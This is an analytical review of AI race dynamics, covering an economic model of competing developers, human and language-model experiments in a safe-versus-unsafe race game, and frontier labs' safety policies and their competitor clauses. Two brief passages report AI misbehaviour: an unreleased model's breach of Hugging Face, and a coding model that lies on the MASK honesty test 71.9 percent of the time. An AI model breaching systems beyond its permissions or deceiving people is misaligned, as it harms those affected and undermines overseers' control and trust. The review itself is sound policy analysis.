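Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much faster AI developers advance when they compete than they would under a common rule limiting them all. The analysis covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

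A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each keeps its business, and one also wins a prize, such as commercial leadership, worth three times as much as a single business. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. A developer that finishes a year before two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

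Safety knowledge grows with time, so a developer that delays is better prepared when it reaches each new level of capability. The drawback is that it also spends longer at each level. Gan combines the two effects into the net amount of hazard that one more month of delay removes, and compares this with the amount a developer would require to accept the delay.

Under a common rule, all three developers finish together and one of them wins the prize whatever the date. Waiting therefore lowers the prize's value to the industry only by the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, and the industry accepts any month of delay that removes at least that much hazard. For a developer acting alone, finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent in discounting and another 2.5 percent in better odds of winning. The developer also ignores two-thirds of the loss from a catastrophe, which falls on its two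 rivals. It therefore accepts delay only if the hazard falls by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month.

The contest accounts for 7.5 points of this and the hazard externality for 0.5. The externality here includes losses to the other developers but not to the public.

Gan then calculates what would happen with each force removed. The 37 months in the table follow from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

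| | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for racing are inputs to the calculation, not its predictions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose numbers are judgments. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose to spend 50 percent on research. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce an 18-month race, and how much longer a common rule would make it.

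The common rule in the table is close to a complete halt. Developers still finish in 69 months because Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months, which multiplies it almost 3,000 times over the period. Investors might not pay for that growth if capability barely improved. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best rule would allow 7.7 percent for research and leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

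In this calibration, more rivals lead to more research spending and higher risk. Two developers spend 11 percent on research and run a 53 percent risk, while four or five spend as much as they can and run an 81 percent risk. Part of the increase comes from dividing the same total hazard among more developers. If each developer instead brings its own full hazard, research shares can fall as developers join, but total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five.

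### How much the contest explains

How much the contest contributes to the risk depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it from 75 to 33 percent, which leaves only 39 percent of the gap due to the contest.

The answers differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the loss triples the weight it gives to every advantage of speed, including the prize. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed:

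| Contest's share of the gap | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The order matters less for policy than it seems, because either remedy alone closes most of the gap in both cases. Making developers bear each other's losses closes 61 percent of the gap at the higher risk and 80 percent at the lower risk.

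The case for blaming the contest weakens further at lower risks. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, Gan cannot fit the calibration, because impatience and the hazard externality would already push developers past the assumed 50 percent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, which is below that limit. But those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be riskier.

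The fit also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then packed into fewer months, so finishing quickly avoids more exposure, and no strength of contest makes 50 percent a stable choice. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, developers race even harder in a short takeoff and spend 95 percent on research.

In Gan's model, a developer earns nothing from serving customers during the takeoff and loses nothing if they leave. In reality, revenue from existing products would give it a reason to move computing power out of research, while the threat of losing customers to a better model would give it a reason to keep computing power there. Gan's results therefore describe the effects of pressure from rivals but offer little evidence about pressure from buyers.

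### One developer's restraint, open source and the accord

If one developer cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the same limit would achieve if it bound all three developers. Most of this reduction comes from the restrained developer contributing less risk itself, since by Gan's formula the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not slowed.

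When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large compared with the value of their existing businesses, and speed up if it is small. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment, but judging by Gan's figures, the response could be weak.

Sharing research findings could have a much larger effect. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because each developer's research would change the danger and the finishing date for everyone in the same proportion. Research would fall to the level of the common rule even if nobody imposed that rule.

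Gan presents this as an ideal. A developer that published late would keep a head start, and keeping research private would give developers a reason to race again. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. The result concerns research findings shared in full, so it does not show that releasing a finished open-weight model would slow anyone down. The calculation also leaves out people who might misuse what developers publish.

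Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from speeding up. It could make the race safer, however. If audits led every developer to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though research would rise to 75 percent. That risk is slightly lower than if one developer almost stopped its research. With the same share for safety, a common rule would lower the risk to about 4 percent.

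The accord does not guarantee a fivefold rise in safety spending, and Gan does not model how well the audits would work. The audits might also help in a way that Gan's model cannot capture, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits that revealed internal progress to rivals would make pacing easier to sustain. But as Gan notes, the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

### Restraint without a government

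Fudenberg and Koh think companies could pace themselves if the danger to their profits were high enough and they could see each other's progress. Between the two cutoffs, they would also need some confidence that the others would do the same. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

The results differ mainly because the developers in Gan's model choose their research shares once and keep them. If one breaks a pledge, the others cannot respond, so the model lacks the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan acknowledges this limit and accepts that observable leads and changing strategies could alter the results. Gan's calculation is therefore weak evidence that a well-monitored agreement would fail. It is better evidence that a developer acting alone achieves little when its rivals do not follow,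 and Fudenberg and Koh conclude the same about a firm whose rival is set on racing.

A weakness of Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful result is that their firms compete forever, so a firm that cheats always has future profits to lose. But Gan's race ends with a prize, and a developer that wins it by cheating may not care what its rivals do afterwards. Retaliation would have to come early enough to change who wins. A developer that left the common rule at the start and raced at full speed would finish in about 18 months, so a six-month delay in detecting it would use up a third of the time its rivals had to respond.

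A government could help by setting a common rule or by making internal progress visible, but the rule might not cover every competitor. In Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a ceiling on risk in the leading country lowers the chance of catastrophe there from 75 to 65 percent if one ignores the country behind it. When the follower keeps racing, the same ceiling raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower can catch up with the leader at full capability. But a different kind of limit, which holds the leader's research to 5 percent of its computing power, gives a global chance of 41 percent even when the follower keeps racing.

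## Experiments with people and language models

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep each other to a safe pace because each responds when the other speeds up. Experiments can test whether people in a race respond to each other this way, but few have involved a trade-off between speed and safety. The most direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, raced in pairs as rival companies.

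### A race between two strangers

The rules were the same for every pair, apart from the level of risk:

- In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe moves it one and a half.
- Two Safe players earn 1 point each for the round, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
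- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so the average is nine rounds.
- The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 points each.
- A winner or tied player may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

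After each round, players saw their rival's choice and how far ahead or behind they were. The paper's formulas give these average earnings, in points, for a player who makes the same choice every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

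At 10 percent, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60 percent, the players face an assurance problem, in which always playing Safe is better only for a player who is at least 68 percent sure that the rival will do the same. At 90 percent, the player needs to be only 3 percent sure.

Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe choices, and even a small lead wins the whole prize. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe in just one of nine rounds wins the race with a 10 percent risk of a setback. This raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Players therefore have an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally, even when choosing it every round would be a poor strategy.

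### The evolutionary model behind the game

The experiment is based on a model developed in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally try something else, rather than work out their best choice. It has three strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe, which starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move.

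Suppose two teams race for a prize B that takes W rounds to reach safely and is so large that income along the way is negligible. Unsafe teams move s times as fast but lose everything with probability p.

- If both teams are safe, each earns B/2W per round on average. If both are unsafe, each earns (1 − p)sB/2W. Both do better being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s.
- Safe play spreads through the population if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe team gets B/2W against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets (1 − p)sB/W against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Safe play therefore spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

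With s = 1.5, as in the experiment, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, every team would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation helps only there. They say that restricting unsafe development below 33 percent would reduce welfare, but they measure welfare only by developers' earnings and leave out harm to the public.

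In a long race, where each round's income matters more than the distant prize, safe and conditionally safe teams tend to take over. Adding conditionally safe teams changes little in a short race, because they retaliate too late to decide who wins. The experiment is closer to a short race, since the prize is worth several times the total a player can earn along the way.

### Predictions that failed

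The 60 and 90 percent treatments fall on either side of the model's 78 percent boundary, so the model predicts much safer play at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered this prediction, filing it publicly before they collected data. They also predicted that participants' general willingness to take risks, measured before the race by a choice between gambles, would affect how often participants chose Unsafe.

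Neither prediction held. Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Their choices between gambles did not predict their choices in the race.

The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing that behaviour differed from the model's predictions. Players in this treatment chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, although one caption reverses the direction of the difference between treatments. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions. The three treatments also ran on different dates and drew different participants. In the 10 percent group, 69 percent were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The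 experiment is therefore weak evidence about how risk itself affects behaviour.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their original predictions failed. Such analyses are more likely to pick up chance patterns, so these findings need a new experiment to confirm them.

The strongest pattern was that players followed their rivals. In the fullest regression, when a player's own last move was Safe and the race was about level, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, this raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 65 percent.

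Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a player inclined to choose Unsafe may provoke the rival into doing the same and then appear to be reacting to the rival. The preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, gives a smaller increase in the odds, by a factor of about 1.3, that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). But this adjustment may hide some real reactions, because players who copy each other end up with similar levels of Unsafe play.

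Falling behind was also associated with more Unsafe choices, though less consistently. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. The pattern seems to reverse after a player's own Unsafe move. The sum of the paper's coefficients implies that players who were ahead were then slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. These results support the claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development less strongly than the paper's title suggests.

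Players who began with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later. This could reflect their temperament or an early attempt to get ahead.

### A fourth strategy

Many participants chose Unsafe in the first round and then responded to what their rival did. None of the three original strategies describes this, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

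The four-strategy model predicts that, when imitation is strong, Always Unsafe will dominate at 10 percent risk, the new strategy at 60 percent and Conditionally Safe at 90 percent. Always Safe never lasts, because a rival can play Unsafe once, then copy its Safe moves and win by half a step.

Conditionally Safe does well at 90 percent partly because a player who loses doesn't risk a setback. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, it chooses Safe once and Unsafe thereafter, so it stays half a step behind and never wins the prize. It earns 16.6 points on average, while playing Unsafe from the start would earn only 6.8. In reality, a developer that comes second may still suffer from an accident caused by the winner.

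The model matches real behaviour only loosely. With strong imitation, it predicts Unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels, while people chose it 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The researchers got closer by assuming weaker imitation and more random switching. Because they fitted the model to the same data, the closer match shows that simple conditional strategies could produce such behaviour, but not that participants used them.

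### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Both researchers from the human experiment are coauthors. The main comparison uses 60 sequences of moves from each of seven models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, and 340 from people.

The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The last column gives the share of weight that a statistical model placed on the rival's previous move when predicting the next choice.

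| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight on rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did but hardly seemed to respond to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5 gave its rival's last move about as much weight as people did but was much more cautious. The figure for Claude Opus 5's response to its rival is misleading because the model and the copy it played against both chose Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk, so the rival's move mostly reflected the risk level.

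People also varied much more than any one model. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into 11 patterns. People used all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. The average behavior of many copies of one model is therefore weak evidence of how a varied group of people would behave.

Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that the researchers tested this way. This does not show that models have risk preferences of their own, because the researchers told them how to behave. People's own risk preferences had almost no relation to how they played.

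It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models might do better, but a sensible-looking choice does not by itself show that a model understood the game.

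### Adding more companies

The study also included races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. Each combination of model, risk level and number of players had ten races.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, but the results neither confirm nor contradict Gan's calculation that developers race harder when there are more of them. The effect of extra rivals cannot be separated from two other changes, because adding players also lengthened the instructions and reduced what companies earn by playing Safe. Companies share a benefit of 4 points in each round, and each company loses 1 point by playing Safe. If everyone plays Safe, each company gains 1 point per round with two players and a third of a point with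 three, but loses a fifth of a point with five.

Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, while GPT-5.4-nano's rate barely changed with position. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to take more risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when behind, probably because Unsafe moves help players take the lead, so the leading group includes more players who were already inclined to choose Unsafe. This also makes the effect of position hard to isolate in the human experiment.

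### From players to companies

These experiments are most useful for studying whether someone who sees a rival cut corners does the same. A participant decides alone within two minutes, with a few pounds at stake, and cannot negotiate with the rival or make a binding promise. In a company, directors may overrule managers, a contract may set a delivery date or require certain tests, and the law may make the company pay for harm. The size of the copying effect therefore cannot be used to estimate how strongly developers copy their rivals, which has to be studied from their actual conduct.

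The game also captures only part of the incentive to hurry, because setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk. If harm also fell on the rival or the public, players might be more careful out of concern for others, or less careful because they would bear less of the harm themselves. The single prize is another limitation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most existing models assume the winner takes everything, although several advanced AI systems could share the market.

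Other experiments include some of the institutions missing from the two-player race. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had three copies of a language model play a developer, a regulator and a user, in single rounds and in games of ten. The developer could give up some of its payoff to comply with safety rules, the regulator could do the same to enforce them, and the user could adopt or refuse the product. In some versions, users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation. In the single-round games, this encouraged trust and safe development when GPT-4o played the roles but led to low trust when Mistral Large did. Both models are now old, and the game has no rival developer, so it doesn't directly test competitive pressure.

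In the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, players take the roles of AI companies and of states such as the United States and China, and compete to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on three facilitators' experience of 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. It relies on the facilitators' judgment and has no comparison group, so it is not a controlled experiment. The game also sets up a race from the start.

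In these games, companies usually ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. The companies usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising them or forming a public-private partnership. Even when players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common.

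## What safety commitments say about rivals

Unlike the players in these games, frontier developers have written down in advance what they would do if a rival cut corners. Their published frameworks set out when they will test, restrict or delay a model, and several contain a *competitor clause*, which makes a promise depend on what rivals do.

The main commitments use four types of wording:

- An unconditional promise applies whatever rivals do.
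- A rival-release exception allows a company to lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.
- A leader's promise applies only while the company is ahead.
- An industry recommendation describes what every developer should do, but the company does not promise to do it alone.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the promise, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic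 harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote about other developers. If one of them passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

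Anthropic also loosened some details without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent testing left teams too little time to improve their methods. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security standard to cover threats from sophisticated insiders. Readers cannot tell from the wording of such changes whether competition influenced them.

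### Version 3.0 and its reasons

Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published on 24 February. It explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

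Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force a very costly slowdown. He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Both remarks appear in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

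The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of its own plans do not depend on rivals. For example, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The industry recommendations are more demanding for the most advanced models, where they call for a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

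### When Anthropic must delay a model

Anthropic's promises to delay its most advanced models now depend on its competitors. The table summarises these promises from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The last row is an inference from the cases the policy leaves out.

| What Anthropic knows about rivals | What it promises for a "highly capable" model |
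|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival close to such a model can show that its risk is contained | Delay until Anthropic's precautions match or exceed theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A close rival is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |

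Anthropic separately promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and costs no more to adopt, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

The promise in the first row is easiest to keep when it applies, because a developer far ahead gains little by hurrying. It ends when the race becomes close and the temptation to hurry is strongest. Waiting can also shrink the lead until the promise no longer applies. If Anthropic were nine months ahead and the smallest significant lead were three months, it would have to wait at most six months while a rival caught up. Both numbers are hypothetical, and the policy does not define "significant".

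The second promise resembles the Conditionally Safe strategy in the experiments, since Anthropic takes care if its rivals do. But a single careless rival cancels it. If each rival had an independent 90 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all of them were careful would be 73 percent with three rivals and 53 percent with six. New entrants could therefore release Anthropic from this promise without gaining any customers. Careful rivals also have to prove that they are careful, and may not want to if the proof would reveal how advanced their models are.

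Both promises to delay apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

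Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Its list of changes includes no revision to the conditions in the table, but Anthropic did clarify when they apply. Under the July wording, a steady overall rate of progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in situations the table does not cover. The current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

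If the danger from AI across the industry is high, Anthropic can argue that its own models add relatively little to it. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. These steps make the decision more visible but do not require Anthropic to stop.

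### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on others making equivalent ones, it could have said so from the start. The commenter calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

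The October 2024 footnote weakens this argument a little, because Anthropic had already said that a careless rival might lead it to lower its safeguards. But the footnote applied only if a rival had crossed a danger threshold or was about to. By Anthropic's own account, this had not happened by February 2026. Anthropic therefore removed the promise without the condition for an exception having been met, which is a larger change than using the exception would have been.

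Anthropic could also argue that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. This limits how much any version can reassure rivals. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company's promise to go slowly affects rivals' behaviour only if they believe the company cannot easily abandon it.

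Anthropic has since made a promise that does not depend on rivals. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes a rule that Dario Amodei announced in November 2026. After training each new leading model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to work on more capable successors, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. The post had dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival slowed down too, as one the company would never have to keep. It criticizes the new rule for letting Anthropic decide for itself what counts as safety work.

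### OpenAI's charter and its exception for rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise that fits none of the four types. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise applies when OpenAI is behind, whereas Anthropic's applies when Anthropic leads. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project was close enough to AGI and safety-conscious enough to qualify.

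A more recent statement, OpenAI's *Our principles*, is less specific. OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This expectation does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for individual models with dangerous capabilities. Under *Preparedness Framework Version 2*, released in April 2025, the company may lower the safeguards it requires for a type of capability if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.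 Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* described the exception as a sign of growing competitive pressure.

These conditions make the exception narrower than a general right to match competitors. A rumour about a rival's model or a rival's fast progress would not be enough to invoke it. The condition about overall risk is probably the weakest, because OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, at a time when it would gain commercially from a favourable answer.

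OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The announcement followed an unreleased model's breach of Hugging Face and evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI still used the existing Framework to justify releasing Astra. It described its safeguards again in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but does not appear to have published the rewritten Framework by the end of that month. It is therefore unclear whether the new version will keep the exception.

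OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards, so that caution does not put a company at a competitive disadvantage. An exception for careless rivals would matter less if every developer had to meet the same standard.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole. Google explains that these safeguards do much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not specify what a rival would have to do before Google could lower its safeguards, or how far it could lower them.

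In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it could not reduce the risk. On a natural reading, a model does not uniquely enable something that people can already do with a competitor's model. A rival's careless release could therefore move Meta's model below the threshold without any change to the model or its safeguards.

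Anthropic avoids this problem in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic compares a model's help with what a team could do without advanced AI, and suggests using the best models of 2023 as the baseline. A dangerous release in 2026 would not raise that baseline. The choice of baseline alone can therefore determine whether a threshold contains a competitor clause.

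xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 contains a numerical limit. As Gallagher describes it, xAI may not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. This limit makes no exception for rivals, but it covers only one kind of behaviour. xAI also interpreted it narrowly, arguing that it did not apply to a coding model that scored 71.9 percent.

All of these companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The text makes no exception for cases where rivals are less careful. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them, so it can write a framework that takes rivals into account. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties.

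### If a rival released a dangerous model

Suppose a rival releases a model that gives amateurs substantial help with biological weapons and has no effective safeguards, and another developer has a similar model almost ready. The table shows how each text applies to the second developer.

| Commitment | Type of wording | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Promise to help a careful rival | Nothing, because this rival is careless |
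| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Unconditional promise | Hold the model back if safeguards cannot keep the risk below its own threshold |
| Anthropic 2.2, 2025 | Unconditional promise with a rival-release exception | Keep the required safeguards, unless it uses the exception and acknowledges the overall risk |
| Anthropic 3.4, 2026 | Unconditional promise on existing safeguards; leader's promise and industry recommendation for more advanced models | Keep its current weapons protections; it need not delay a highly capable model if a careless rival is close |
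| OpenAI Framework, 2025 | Rival-release exception | Keep its safeguards, or publicly lower them to a level still above the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Industry recommendation | Nothing definite, since adoption may depend on other developers |
| Meta, 2025 | Unconditional promise with a relative threshold | Stop only if its own model would still "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| xAI, 2025 | Unconditional promise | Obey the honesty limit, which does not address this danger |

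Anthropic's current policy is stricter in this case than its critics' account of version 3.0 might suggest. The rival's release would not allow Anthropic to remove its protections against biological weapons, whereas a footnote in version 2.2 might have allowed it. The current policy is weaker for systems that can automate AI research, because it would not commit Anthropic to delay if a careless rival were close behind.

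In this section, saying that a developer "has to" do something means only that the published text requires it. A California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. But Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law, and that this document sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. The more detailed promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary.

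The texts also show what companies permit themselves to do, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, according to a passage from Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No condition in the table of promised delays clearly required this. A company can also break an unconditional promise, or interpret it so that it no longer binds the company.

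### Whether stopping alone helps

Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe. Gan's calculation partly supports this, because one developer almost stopping its research reduced the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. But the calculation leaves out the safety research and political influence that a developer might lose by falling behind, which are central to Anthropic's argument.

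The defence also equates a pause with leaving the race, but the original policy required a pause only until safeguards were ready. A developer would probably keep most of its staff, customers and influence if it paused for a few weeks, but might not if it paused for two years. The argument for dropping the promise is therefore strongest for safeguards that would take years to develop, such as protection against the most capable states.

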